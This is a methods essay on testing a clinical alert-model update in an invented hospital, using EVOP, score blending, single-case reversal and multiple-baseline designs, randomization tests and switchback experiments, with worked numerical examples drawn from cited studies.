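### How many cycles a decision takes

Whether 2.7 minutes is a real difference depends on the noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single day's result around what that week and that condition would normally give. After n cycles, the average for each condition has a variance of σ²/n. A main effect is half of a sum and difference of four such averages, so its variance is ¼ × 4 × σ²/n, or σ²/n again. Two standard errors, the usual limit for calling an effect real, come to

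2σ/√n.

The change in mean weights each corner by 1/5 and the centre by −4/5. The squared weights add up to 0.8, and twice the square root of 0.8 is 1.79, so the limit is 1.79σ/√n.

If σ is 4 minutes in the invented hospital, the limits after 16 cycles are 2.0 and 1.8 minutes. The threshold's effect is beyond its limit, but the quiet period's is not. The hospital could move the threshold to 61, subject to the doubt about missed patients, and start a new phase there.

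Turning the formula round gives the number of cycles at which a true effect equals its limit:

| True effect | Cycles | Hospital, one day per condition | Plant, one hour per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 4 | 4 weeks | 20 hours |
| 0.5σ | 16 | 16 weeks | 3 days |
| 0.25σ | 64 | 64 weeks | 13 days |
| 0.05σ | 1,600 | 31 years | 11 months |

These figures are optimistic. When the true effect equals the limit, the estimate is as likely to fall short of it as to exceed it, so the test has only about 50% power. Reaching 80% power takes twice as many cycles, about 32 for an effect of 0.5σ. The formula also assumes no autocorrelation, no carryover and a single planned analysis, but a committee would normally check the board every week.

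In a factory, a wrong decision does limited harm. If the committee moves to a corner that is no better, the next phase will probably correct it. If it overlooks a real improvement, the plant carries on as before. In Rutten's simulations, low power even works better for slow or drifting processes, where waiting for certainty does more harm than an occasional wrong move. But if a low-power test overlooks a harm in a model update, the organization installs the harmful version and may stop looking for problems.

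### Why a smaller step can do more harm

Smaller steps are more cautious, but their effects take more data to detect. If an effect is proportional to the size of the step, dividing the step by 10 also divides the effect by 10. The required number of cycles grows with the square of the ratio of σ to the effect, so it rises by a factor of 100. Finding out whether the settings are already at their best is harder still, because the change in mean depends on how sharply performance bends around the centre and shrinks with the square of the step. A step one tenth as large therefore needs 10,000 times the data.

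When effects are proportional, taking steps on both sides of the current settings does little net harm during the test, because the corners on one side gain about as much as the corners on the other side lose. A model update has no such balance, because every step moves from the incumbent towards the candidate.

Suppose that in the invented hospital the candidate would slow the response team by 4 minutes, the same size as σ. The hospital compares it directly with the incumbent, giving each version m days. The limit for a difference between two such averages is 2σ√(2/m), which equals 4 minutes when m is 8. A change one tenth as large would slow the team by 0.4 minutes and would take 800 days on each side to reach its limit. Adding up the extra delay over the days of exposure gives:

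- full change: 8 days × 4 minutes = 32 minutes
- one-tenth change: 800 days × 0.4 minutes = 320 minutes

So the small step does ten times as much total harm before anyone could detect it in the averages, which makes small steps a poor way to find a modest, steady harm. Their advantage is that no single day is much worse than usual, and if something goes dramatically wrong, staff can react before many patients have suffered.

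### What happened in industry

Rutten reports that plant supervisors usually insist on the smallest change they can measure, which then requires an impractical number of cycles. In a 1974 survey that Rutten cites, the most common reason for not using evolutionary operation (EVOP) was reluctance to disturb a manufacturing process. Supervisors also refused to risk any substandard product and distrusted statistical tests that contradicted their own experience.

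Where companies did use EVOP, some of the results were large. Among the cases in Rutten's review:

- An enzyme manufacturer varied acidity, temperature and nutrient dose in a fermentation process and raised its yield by 45%. It split the experiment into two blocks so that conditions had to stay steady for only four or five batches at a time.
- A chemical plant making latex varied temperature, stirring rate and the time over which it added ingredients. It found that it could shorten production and still reach the required quality, which raised throughput by about 25%.
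- An automatic version controlled the speed of a rock crusher as its parts wore down. The developers put the potential gain over a fixed speed at 5% to 20%, but the method could not keep up with short-term changes in the rock.

These are published successes, so they are weak evidence of how often EVOP fails. Rutten also mentions a 1967 account of mineral processing in which large, uncontrolled variations in the raw material caused difficulties at some sites, and hospital patients vary at least as much as that material.

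Factories seem to have used the method less after the first two decades, although companies may have used it without publishing. Rutten suggests that engineers turned to models based on physics and chemistry in the 1970s. Most of the later applications in the review are laboratory fermentation studies, which don't supply customers. A database search for 2000 to 2014 found just over 100 publications on EVOP and more than 37,000 on response surface methodology, the family of larger experiments that EVOP grew out of.

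Labour was another obstacle. According to *Identifying need for new factors in EVOP*, teams ran the method by hand, with daily or weekly meetings, until an automated version appeared in 2002. An automated system needs a way to detect when the settings it varies no longer explain the results. One check compares two estimates of the noise. The first is the ordinary variance, s². The second, q², is half the average squared difference between consecutive measurements. The two are about equal in a steady process, but a slow drift raises s² much more than q².

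Rutten describes a pet food factory that used this check while its system adjusted two oven temperatures to control the moisture of the finished pellets. After 18 hours, the check showed that the process had become unstable. The engineers brought the product back to its target by adjusting the flow through the oven and the moisture of the incoming pellets instead. The cause turned out to be a rainstorm that had raised the humidity. A hospital could apply the same arithmetic to its response times. A large gap between s² and q² would suggest that something other than the tested settings was changing.

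### The simplex variant

With two settings, a full cycle takes five runs. With six settings, the corners alone take 64, which is one reason Bender and colleagues advise limiting a study to one or two. In the 1960s Spendley, Hext and Himsworth introduced a quicker version, *simplex EVOP*, which needs only one more starting condition than there are settings. With two settings, the conditions form a triangle. The operator discards the worst corner and replaces it with its mirror image on the far side of the other two:

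new point = sum of the two better points − worst point.

Suppose the invented hospital tries a threshold of 60 with a four-hour quiet period, 61 with four hours, and 60 with five hours. If the first performs worst, the hospital next tries 61 with five hours. Each later step takes only one new run, so the triangle can move quickly across a wide range of settings.

The weakness is that each decision rests on single measurements, so one unusual day can turn the triangle in the wrong direction or hold it in a bad place. If a corner survives three triangles in a row, the usual remedy is to measure it again in case its result was lucky. In Rutten's simulations, the simplex did better with little noise, and ordinary EVOP did better with a lot of noise or more than three settings. The invented hospital's triangle would mostly wander, because the conditions differ by only 1 to 3 minutes and the daily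 noise is 4 minutes.

The Nelder–Mead method, a well-known variant of the fixed-size simplex, lets the triangle grow and shrink. Rutten considers it unsuitable for full-scale production, because a growing triangle may reach settings that spoil the product and a shrinking one makes changes too small to detect through the noise. Torczon and Trosset note that it can settle on a point that is not the best, even for smooth functions without noise. *EVOP Design of Experiments* (2003) still recommends the fixed-size sequential simplex for high-volume production lines that cannot stop for an experiment, and *Track 1*, from the proceedings of a mining congress, explains how to run it.

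### What can move gradually in a model update

EVOP needs settings that can take intermediate values, such as an alert threshold. The team can use stored scores to see in advance which patients a move from 60 to 61 would affect. But changing the threshold only adjusts one version of the model and doesn't move the system gradually from the current version to the candidate. The two versions may also use the scale differently. If a score of 60 means a 30% risk in one and a 20% risk in the other, switching versions at the same threshold could sharply change the number of alerts.

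A *blend* does lead from one version to the other. The system calculates both scores and uses

blended score = (1 − w) × incumbent's score + w × candidate's score.

The hospital runs the incumbent model at w = 0 and the candidate at w = 1. An operator can raise w a little at a time and lower it just as easily.

In a plant controller, the operator can instead limit how far the candidate may depart from the incumbent. If the incumbent would open a valve to 50% and the candidate to 70%, a limit of 2 percentage points gives 52%. A blend with 10% weight on the candidate also gives 52%, but it would move further from the incumbent if the two versions disagreed more. The limit caps the departure of each action but not the cumulative effect, since a slightly excessive inflow can still overfill a tank if it continues for hours.

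A few controllers have been adjusted this way. Rutten changed a badminton-playing robot's speed and acceleration in small steps and cut its energy use by 5% compared with the existing energy-saving controller. Rutten also describes a simulated industrial controller that uses EVOP to find new parameters whenever its model needs an update. It controlled the process better than a standard self-tuning controller. Both cases involve only a handful of numerical settings, whereas a retrained model may differ from the old one in millions of parameters at once.

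Real-time optimization, a related field, chooses a plant's settings by combining live measurements with an imperfect model of the plant. In *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes*, Papasavvas (2021) considers only settings that can vary continuously, not yes-or-no choices. Even then, Papasavvas finds that one popular technique has a non-negligible risk of breaking the plant's operating limits while moving toward better settings, and proposes a modification to reduce that risk.

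Many parts of an update are yes-or-no choices that cannot be partly applied to a patient. A model either uses a new laboratory test or does not, and nurses see either the old alert screen or the new one. Using the candidate for a tenth of the patients would not be a small step in Box's sense, because each of those patients would get the full change. The invented hospital also cannot split its patients this way, because they all share one response team.

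### How a blend can mislead

Alerts can change abruptly even when w, the candidate's weight, rises gradually. In the invented hospital, where the threshold is 60, one patient scores 50 with the incumbent and 75 with the candidate. The blended score does not pass 60 until w exceeds 0.4. If the candidate is wrong about patients like this one, the hospital could raise the weight to 40% without seeing any sign of the error. Another patient scores 62 with the incumbent and 20 with the candidate. At a weight of 5%, the blended score is 59.9 and the alert disappears. Even a small first step can therefore remove an alert on which the two versions disagree strongly, and a good result at 10% is weak evidence of what will happen at 50%.

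A blend can also flag more or fewer patients in total than either version, even though it agrees with at least one of them on every patient. It always agrees with one because two scores on the same side of 60 have an average on that side too. Suppose that, of the 50 patients a week on whom the invented versions disagree, the incumbent alone flags 25 and the candidate alone flags the other 25. If each of these patients scores 65 with one version and 45 with the other, an equal blend gives them all 55 and flags none, so the response team gets 25 fewer calls a week than under either version. If the scores are 90 and 50, the blend gives them all 70 and flags all 50, so the team gets 25 more.

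When the model is a controller, even a single decision that blends the old and new versions' outputs can be worse than either version's own decision. For example, one version might prevent a build-up of pressure by fully opening a relief valve, and the other by shutting off the feed. Opening the valve halfway and halving the feed may not be enough to prevent it.

Blending can even make a poor candidate look good, because two scores with unrelated errors partly correct each other when averaged. Suppose the candidate's errors have twice the variance of the incumbent's. With a 20% weight on the candidate, the variance of the blend's errors is 0.8² + 0.2² × 2 = 0.72 times the incumbent's. The hospital would see a real improvement at 20%, conclude that the candidate was better, and lose the whole gain by continuing to 100%. In practice the improvement would usually be smaller, because two versions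 trained on much the same data make many of the same errors. But a trend at low weights still doesn't reliably show how the candidate would perform alone. If the blend did well, the hospital should consider keeping it.

The averages on an information board can also hide a single serious failure. A candidate could do slightly better for 49 of the 50 patients and fail to raise an alert for the other, who then dies, and the average response time would not show it. Box could reasonably judge a condition by its average because a factory can usually scrap or rework a bad batch.

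The hospital can reduce this risk by reviewing individual cases. If it logged both scores during the shadow run, it can list the patients whose alerts would have changed between one weight and the next, and have clinicians read their charts before it takes the step. It can then choose the steps by how many alerts they change rather than by equal increases in w. Small steps are then useful for limiting how many unfamiliar decisions reach the ward at once, even though each step will not last long enough for a modest difference to show in the averages.

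Staff habits are harder to test this way. Rutten's conditions for using EVOP include a process that settles quickly after a change and a result that is available soon afterwards. A reactor may settle within an hour, but nurses take weeks to learn how far to trust a new set of alerts, and they can't learn this if the system changes every day. To find out how they work with the candidate, the hospital has to run it at full weight for long enough that new habits form.

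## Switching between versions a few times

If the hospital runs the candidate at full weight but makes the change only once, it gets a before-and-after comparison, which other events can distort. Psychologists and doctors face the same problem when they want to know whether a treatment worked for one patient. They start and stop the treatment several times, or start it on different dates for different problems, and check whether the outcome changes each time.

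### One subject as its own control

Researchers call this a *single-case design*. They measure one unit repeatedly under different conditions and compare it with itself. *Single-Case Design Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010) counts a whole classroom or community as a single case, so a hospital with one alert system also qualifies. When the unit is one patient, doctors call the design an *N-of-1 trial*. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine places randomized N-of-1 trials among its highest levels of evidence, according to *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* (Tanious and Onghena, 2019).

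By convention, A stands for the old condition and B for the new one. A single switch is an AB design, and one coincidence, such as the end of an influenza wave, can explain its result. In an ABAB design, the hospital then goes back to the incumbent and later returns to the candidate. If the outcome changes at every switch, influenza could explain the whole pattern only by ending at the first switch, coming back at the second and ending again at the third.

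Choosing when to switch based on the results can also bias the comparison. Single-case researchers have traditionally waited for the measurements to settle before changing anything. But if a hospital went back to the incumbent after every bad week, the following week would usually be better by chance alone, which would make the incumbent look better than it is.

Switching repeatedly cannot separate the candidate's effect from that of anything that always comes with it. If the vendor's support staff are on the wards only while the candidate is running, the hospital is testing the candidate and the extra help together, however often it switches.

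### What each design requires

In a *reversal design*, the hospital runs the incumbent, the candidate, the incumbent again and the candidate again, each for several weeks. The hospital must be able and willing to reinstall the incumbent, and any change in the outcome must reverse when it does.

An *alternating design* switches versions much more often, perhaps every day, and compares all the days under one version with all the days under the other. It suits systems where an effect appears and disappears within a single period, so it cannot test anything that depends on nurses' habits. Lingering effects are the main difficulty with any schedule of many short periods.

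A *multiple-baseline design* introduces the candidate on different dates in different parts of the system, without switching any part back. A hospital might start with the medical wards, then add the surgical wards, then the cancer wards. The parts could also be tasks (sepsis alerts before breathing alerts) or, in a plant, separate boilers. The software must be able to run both versions at once, and what happens in one part should have little effect on the others.

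### How many switches are enough

The document by Kratochwill and colleagues contains standards that a panel of experts wrote for the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government program that reviews education research. The panel required at least three attempts to demonstrate an effect, at three different points in time. An ABAB design has three changes of condition and so just qualifies, while AB and ABA designs fail. A later edition, from the What Works Clearinghouse (2022), kept this rule but changed some of the other minimums. For the top rating, they are:

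| Design | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Four phases, five measurements in each | Four phases, six measurements in the first and five in each of the others |
| Alternating | Five repetitions of the alternating sequence | Five measurements per condition, normally no more than two in a row |
| Multiple baseline | Six phases (three parts, before and after), five measurements in each | Six phases, six measurements before each start and five after |

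In both editions, a reversal or multiple-baseline study with only three measurements per phase can still get a lower rating, "with reservations".

These numbers are based largely on convention and expert judgment. Kratochwill and colleagues admit that there is "no formal basis" for requiring three demonstrations and call the rule a norm that researchers and textbooks follow. The 2022 edition still describes it as professional convention, and calls for six measurements in the first phase because a small group of experts thought this reasonable. CEC-DR (2021), a body of special-education researchers, had argued that the minimum of five was already making good research harder.

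There are good reasons to repeat a change, but three is not a special threshold. The minimums are also a poor measure of how much information a hospital has. By measuring every day instead of every week, the invented hospital could meet the 2022 standard for a reversal design in 21 days, but all five days of a phase could then fall within one staff shortage.

Under an exception in the 2022 edition, a phase with only three measurements counts as long enough if all three are identical. This is sensible for a pupil who gets every answer wrong three times in a row, but it would be risky in a hospital. A ward that averages one death a month will go three weeks without any about half the time, so three weekly counts of zero don't show that the ward has become safer.

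The 2010 panel relied on trained reviewers to judge from a graph whether an effect is present. They look at the average, trend and spread in each phase, how soon the outcome changes after a switch, and how much the phases overlap. Three demonstrations of an effect count as strong evidence if there are no failures, and as moderate evidence if there is at least one. The 2022 edition adds a numerical check on whether the outcome was already improving before the first switch and whether it moved back afterwards. Much still depends on judgment, which is a good reason to add a formal test.

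### A randomization test, worked through

For a *randomization test*, the experimenter lists every acceptable schedule, draws one at random and follows it. The experimenter then recalculates the result as if each of the other schedules had been used, keeping the measurements in their original order. The p-value is the share of all the schedules, including the one followed, that give a value at least as large as the actual result. If the treatment makes no difference, a very small p-value is unlikely.

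Tanious and Onghena apply the test to a 35-year-old woman with a brain injury. Therapists measured how well she processed information 24 times, as a percentage score. She had standard occupational therapy for six measurements, a newer method for six, and then the same two phases again. Her averages were 29.67, 63.67, 54.33 and 85.67. The test statistic is the sum of the two averages under the new method minus the sum of the two under standard therapy:

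(63.67 + 85.67) − (29.67 + 54.33) ≈ 65.33.

Tanious and Onghena describe this as an average improvement of 65.33%, but that figure is the sum of two differences. The average improvement is half as large, about 32.7 percentage points.

The next step is to count the schedules. Each of the four phases must have at least three measurements, which accounts for 12 of the 24. The other 12 can go to any of the phases. Splitting 12 measurements among four phases is like placing three dividers in a row of 15 positions, so the number of schedules is

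(15 × 14 × 13) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 455.

None of the other 454 schedules gives a result as large as 65.33, so p = 1/455, or about 0.002.

That p-value is valid only if someone drew the schedule at random from those 455. *Power of a randomization test* stresses that the experimenter must set the range of possible starting dates in advance and then pick one at random. Tanious and Onghena chose their list of schedules for illustration, and four equal phases of six look more planned than random. The example is therefore more useful for learning the calculation than as evidence about the therapy.

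### The same test over 24 weeks in the hospital

Suppose the invented hospital plans a 24-week test with four phases of at least three weeks each. Its outcome is the average time that patients in urgent need wait for help, including patients for whom neither version raised an alert, so that a version cannot improve its result by missing people. A computer draws one of the 455 schedules, and the hospital records these invented results:

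| Weeks | Version | Average wait in each week (minutes) | Phase average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Incumbent | 41, 38, 40, 42, 39 | 40 |
| 6–12 | Candidate | 33, 30, 31, 29, 32, 31, 31 | 31 |
| 13–18 | Incumbent | 37, 39, 38, 40, 36, 38 | 38 |
| 19–24 | Candidate | 31, 28, 30, 29, 32, 30 | 30 |

A shorter wait is better, so the hospital subtracts the candidate's averages from the incumbent's: (40 + 38) − (31 + 30) = 17 minutes. Each version has two averages, so the hospital divides by 2 and finds that the candidate shortens the wait by 8.5 minutes on average.

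The hospital then recalculates the statistic as if it had followed a different schedule. If the phases had lasted three, three, three and 15 weeks, the same 24 numbers would give averages of 39.7, 38, 30 and 33.5, and the statistic would be −1.8. The next highest value after the actual 17 is 16.45, from the schedule in which the second switch comes one week later. Since no other schedule reaches 17, p is again 1/455.

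The test remains valid when neighboring weeks resemble each other. In *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments*, Manolov and Onghena (2023) explain that the measurements stay in order and only the labels change, so any autocorrelation is the same under every schedule. Autocorrelation can still make a real effect harder to detect. The invented effect is several times larger than the week-to-week variation, and a smaller one could easily go undetected in 24 weeks.

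Suppose the hospital will accept an extra wait of up to 2 minutes. It can use the same data to test whether the candidate exceeds that limit. It assumes that the candidate adds exactly 2 minutes, subtracts 2 minutes from the wait in every candidate week and repeats the test. The real schedule still gives the largest result, so the hospital can reject an increase of 2 minutes or more, with p = 1/455. Repeating this with other values gives a range of effects that fit the data. The method assumes that the candidate has the same effect every week and that the effect stops when the incumbent returns.

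The hospital must choose the statistic before it sees the results. If it expects staff to need two weeks to adjust, it can exclude the first two weeks of every phase, but it should then make the phases longer. Trying several delays and reporting the best one would produce too many false alarms unless the hospital corrected for the number of delays it tried.

### Why the number of schedules matters

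Even perfect results cannot give a p-value below one divided by the number of possible switching schedules. *Type I error rates and power of two randomization test procedures* (Manolov and Tanious, 2023) reports that 20 measurements split into four phases of at least three measurements each allow 165 schedules, while 15 measurements split the same way allow 20 schedules. A test with one measurement a week for 15 weeks could therefore reach a p-value of 0.05 at best.

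Longer minimum phases would give a clearer picture of each version, but they would also weaken the test of whether the switches caused the difference. If the invented hospital followed the 2022 standard, it would need at least six weeks in the first phase and five in each of the others. That leaves three spare weeks out of 24, and there are 20 ways to distribute them, so the lowest possible p-value would rise from 0.002 to 0.05. With weekly measurements, I would rather extend the trial than accept shorter phases or a weaker test.

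The hospital can escape this choice by running for longer. With the same minimums, a 30-week test would allow 220 schedules.

Alternating designs can run into the same limit. Tanious and Onghena describe a study of women on the contraceptive pill, each of whom took a hormone supplement for three menstrual cycles and a placebo for three, with no more than two cycles of either in a row. Only 14 orders satisfy that rule, so the smallest possible p-value for any one woman was 1/14, or about 0.07. Her result could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold however well the supplement worked.

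### Keeping expectations out of the ratings

Someone in the hypothetical hospital has to read charts and decide which patients needed urgent help and when. A reviewer who knows the candidate model was live and hopes it works may record the emergency as starting a few minutes later, which makes the wait look shorter. Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient over the months. If they read the charts week by week, this change can look like an effect of the last switch.

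The hospital can reduce both problems by waiting until the test is over, removing dates and traces of the alerts from the charts, and giving the charts to reviewers in random order. Reviewers will still be able to tell the version from some charts, for example when a nurse's note mentions an alert.

The 2022 standards call for a second rater on at least 20% of the measurements. The two raters must agree at least 80% of the time, or reach 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, a score that corrects for chance agreement. This check catches careless or vague ratings, but two reviewers who know which version was live can share a bias and still agree.

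It is harder to keep ward staff from knowing which version is running. In *Treatment of Anxiety in Athletes Using Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, neither the athletes nor their assessors could be blind to the start of therapy. A model update is sometimes easier to hide, because two versions can use the same alert screen. The hospital could then tell nurses that versions will change during the year but not when, as long as the nurses don't need new training to use the candidate safely.

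### When going back does not work

The woman with the brain injury scored about 30% in her first phase of standard therapy and 54% in the second. She may have kept some of what the new method taught her or been recovering anyway. Either way, the second standard phase was no longer a clean baseline for judging the new method.

Hospital staff also carry habits from one phase to the next. Suppose the candidate raises so many false alerts that nurses respond more slowly, and the average wait rises from 20 minutes to 24. When the incumbent returns, the nurses are still wary, and the wait falls only to 22. It rises to 24 again when the candidate returns for the last phase. The average difference between the versions is now 3 minutes, although the candidate added 4. These habits make the versions look more alike, so they can hide harm caused by an update.

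The records may have changed too, for instance because the candidate prompted more blood tests. Engineers may have converted the database to a format that the incumbent cannot read. The hospital should test switching back to the incumbent before the experiment starts, since it needs to be able to do so in an emergency anyway.

The What Works Clearinghouse gives a reversal study at most its lower rating if the outcome does not return to its original level. Kratochwill and colleagues recommend a multiple-baseline design instead for changes that are likely to be permanent.

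Sometimes the hospital should not return to the old version, even if the outcome would revert. After a good first phase with the candidate, clinicians may object to returning patients to a version that they now believe is worse. One good phase gives only an AB comparison, which is weak evidence, so a short return may be easier to justify than it first appears. This argument for switching back is much weaker if the difference involves deaths. The case for continuing to switch is weaker still after a bad first phase, because completing the schedule would mean deliberately bringing back a version that seems to have hurt people. Even the 2010 panel, which normally required at least three measurements per phase, suggested that one or two might be enough when the behavior under study was severe self-injury.

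The hospital should therefore write down in advance what would make it stop. If it stops early, it cannot analyze the results as though it had completed the schedule, and it may have to accept a less certain answer.

### Updating one part of the hospital at a time

Introducing the update in stages avoids having to switch back to the old version. Suppose a hospital updates the model in its medical wards in week 7, its surgical wards in week 13 and its cancer wards in week 19. If the new version shortens waits, they should fall in each group of wards soon after that group switches and stay about the same in the groups that have not yet switched.

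With this pattern, the hospital can compare each group with its own past, and updated wards with wards still waiting. Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations* that the comparison with the past provides most of the evidence. If the update dates are far enough apart, no single event can explain a change in more than one group. They write in a reply to a critic, *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs*, that explaining away three changes would take three separate and perfectly timed coincidences.

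They trust the comparison between groups less. A new head nurse on the surgical wards would affect only those wards, so stable results elsewhere would not reveal the coincidence. Other methodologists consider this comparison essential, and a study fails the 2022 standards if it does not measure all the parts over the same period. A single hospital can easily measure all its wards at the same time, so it can use both comparisons.

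The design is stronger if the hospital also draws the start dates at random. With three groups and fixed dates, there are only six possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Suppose instead that each group can start in any week from 7 to 20 of a 24-week test, with at least four weeks between one start and the next. There are then 56 acceptable sets of dates and six ways to assign each set to the groups, which makes 336 schedules. The analysis has to use the same list of schedules as the draw, so if engineers can install the update only in certain weeks, the hospital must leave the other weeks out of both.

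If the system has no separable parts, the hospital may be left with one switch, although it can still choose the date at random.

### When the update spills over

A multiple-baseline design depends on two assumptions that are in tension. The treatment must affect only the part that receives it, or the untreated parts will change too early. But an outside event must affect every part, or comparing the parts will not expose it. Slocum and colleagues credit this point to Kazdin and Kopel, who raised it in 1975.

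The invented hospital violates the first assumption because all its wards share one response team. Suppose the candidate raises more alerts, and each group of wards that switches adds one minute to everyone's wait. The average wait rises from 20 minutes to 21, 22 and then 23 in all the wards at once. When a group switches, its wait rises no more than the other groups' waits, so comparing the groups shows no effect, even though every patient now waits three minutes longer.

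Staggering is therefore a poor way to test the update's effect on the team's workload. It works better for effects that stay within a ward, such as whether nurses check a patient after an alert. Even then, nurses who cover shifts on other wards can bring new habits there. Staggering by task may be worse, since a nurse who stops trusting the new sepsis alerts may also stop trusting the others.

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a large trial of a sepsis alert in Saudi Arabia. The researchers divided 45 wards in five hospitals into nine groups and turned on the alert in one more group every two months, in random order. In the waiting wards, the alert ran silently, so the researchers knew which patients would have triggered it. They told each group its start date only a month ahead, which left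 time for training. Statisticians call this a *stepped-wedge trial*, which resembles a multiple-baseline design with many more parts.

The separation between wards was imperfect. According to a summary by Critical Care Reviews, nurses acknowledged an alert for 73% of patients who triggered one in the active wards. They also did so for 12% in the wards where the alert was supposed to be silent, probably because patients moved between wards and some wards were in transition. Such spillover usually makes an effect look smaller.

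A bigger problem was that every ward had the silent alert first and the active alert later, and the COVID-19 pandemic began during the trial. About 12% of patients in the active group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5% in the silent group. The raw death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% with the active alert and 3.1% with the silent alert. After the researchers adjusted for time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with the active alert. The adjustment is reasonable, but the apparent benefit depends on it.

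The invented hospital has only three groups of wards, so it would have far less data for such an adjustment. If conditions worsened steadily during its 24 weeks, the candidate would run under the worst conditions in every group. A reversal design handles a steady trend better because the incumbent also runs late in the test.

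## Switching on a randomized schedule when effects linger

A reversal design relies on three changes of version. If each version's effects fade within hours or days, an organization can instead make dozens of changes, choosing the next version by coin flip each time. Ride-hailing and delivery companies run experiments of this kind, called switchbacks, in which they apply one pricing or dispatch rule to a whole city for an hour or two and then flip the coin again. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (Ham, Lindon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the practice is routine at DoorDash, Lyft and Uber.

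A switchback's precision depends mainly on the number of coin flips, which is much smaller than the number of measurements. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a company that compares fares of $2.20 and $2 per mile over 20,000 ride requests, flipping the coin once every 1,000 requests. The company gets 20,000 outcomes but only 20 independent assignments. The invented hospital, with 1,000 admissions and one flip a week, would have the same numbers after 20 weeks.

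### What the experiment estimates

Once the hospital has decided, it will run one version all the time. The switchback therefore estimates the average, over all periods, of

outcome if the candidate had been running all along − outcome if the incumbent had been running all along.

In *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs for Designing Simultaneous Temporal Experiments*, Xiong, Chin and Taylor call this the global average treatment effect. No period can show both outcomes, and a period just after a change may show neither, because effects of the earlier condition can linger. Just after a city changes its fares, drivers are still in the places they chose under the old ones. Just after the hospital changes versions, the response team may still be working through the previous version's alerts. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*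 that carryover can also be technical, because a new version may take time to reach the screen.

Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover lasts at most m periods, so an outcome depends only on the versions running in that period and in the m periods before it. They also assume that nobody reacts to a change before it happens. They need no model of trends, seasons or autocorrelation, because their analysis treats the coin flips as the only source of randomness. A bad influenza season can still make the estimate noisy, but it does not bias the estimate toward either version on average over all the schedules the coin could produce.

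### When to flip the coin

The operator keeps a period's outcome only if the same version ran in that period and the m periods before it. Frequent flips produce few such runs, so the operator throws away most of the data, while infrequent flips produce long runs but few independent comparisons.

Bojinov and colleagues looked for the schedule with the smallest error under the least favorable pattern of outcomes. They prove that the coin should be fair. When the test length is a multiple of m, and at least four times m, the operator should flip at period 1, again at period 2m + 1, and then every m periods, stopping early enough for the last block to last 2m periods. (A *block* is the stretch of time that one flip decides.)

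Flipping every m periods still produces usable outcomes, although a block of m periods is too short to supply one by itself. Half the time, the next flip picks the same version, and the two blocks join into a run that is long enough. A middle flip affects its own m periods and the m after them. The first m periods of the first block can't be used because their history is unknown, and the last block has no later periods to affect, so both blocks are made longer to give every flip the same influence on the estimate.

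The exact timing of the coin flips matters less than their rough frequency. In simulations with 120 periods and an m of 2, the worst-case variance was about 4% higher when Bojinov and colleagues flipped the coin every three periods, and 26% higher when they flipped it every period.

How often the company should flip depends on how long carryover lasts. If it lasts two hours, the company should flip every two hours, whether it records outcomes by the hour or the half-hour. Flipping much less often than that wastes data. If carryover lasts one minute, a company that flips every hour gives up most of the independent comparisons it could have made.

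### Twelve periods, worked through

Suppose the invented hospital runs a 12-day test and assumes carryover lasts at most two days, so m is 2. It flips the coin on days 1, 5, 7 and 9, which gives blocks of four, two, two and four days. The flips assign the candidate to the first two blocks and the incumbent to the last two.

The hospital divides each outcome it keeps by the probability that the coin flips would produce the run that outcome requires. One flip decides the run for day 3, so the probability is 1/2 and the outcome counts twice. Two flips decide the run for day 5, and the probability that both pick the candidate is 1/4, so that outcome counts four times.

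| Days | Version | Average wait (minutes) | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Candidate | 33 | 0 | Fewer than two earlier days in the test |
| 3–4 | Candidate | 31 | 2 | One flip decides the run |
| 5–6 | Candidate | 31 | 4 | Two flips decide the run |
| 7–8 | Incumbent | 36 | 0 | Candidate ran within the previous two days |
| 9–10 | Incumbent | 40 | 4 | Two flips decide the run |
| 11–12 | Incumbent | 40 | 2 | One flip decides the run |

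The candidate's weighted total is 2 × 2 × 31 + 2 × 4 × 31 = 372, and the incumbent's is 2 × 4 × 40 + 2 × 2 × 40 = 480. Ten days, from day 3 to day 12, could have counted, so the estimate is

(372 − 480) / 10 = −10.8 minutes.

A plain comparison of the days that the hospital kept gives −9 minutes. The two estimates differ because the weighted formula is correct on average over all 16 possible results of the four flips, but its estimate from any single result can be far from the true effect. If all four flips had picked the candidate, the weights would add up to 32 and the formula would give 32 × 31 / 10, or about 99, so the hospital would conclude that the candidate adds 99 minutes to a 31-minute wait.

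To remedy this, the hospital can forecast each day's wait before the flip and analyze only the difference between the actual wait and the forecast. If the forecast is 36 minutes for every day, the all-candidate result becomes 32 × (31 − 36) / 10 = −16 minutes, which is still poor but no longer absurd. The estimate of −10.8 does not change, because the two versions carry equal weight in that draw. Alternatively, the hospital can divide each version's total by the sum of the weights actually used for that version. This gives −9 here, but it cannot be computed if one version has no usable days.

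Twelve periods are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to base a decision on. With 16 possible schedules, a randomization test cannot give a p-value below 1/16.

### When the assumed carryover is wrong

Bojinov and colleagues simulated a treatment that adds 1 to the outcome in the current period and in each of the next two. Continuous use therefore adds 3, and the true m is 2. They analyzed 120 periods under three assumptions:

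| Assumed carryover | Average estimate | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period (too short) | 2.02 | 4.00 |
| 2 periods (correct) | 3.02 | 7.96 |
| 3 periods (too long) | 3.01 | 11.92 |

Setting m, the assumed length of the carryover, too high leaves the estimate correct on average but raises its variance by half. If m is too low, the estimate misses a third of the effect, and its smaller variance makes the wrong answer look more precise. The paper concludes that assuming slightly too much carryover is better than assuming much too little.

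Setting m too low can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose a new version shortens waits by 2 minutes on the day it runs, but its extra alerts tire the response team and add 1.5 minutes on each of the next two days. Continuous use would make waits 1 minute longer, but an analysis that assumes only one day of carryover would give an estimate of half a minute shorter.

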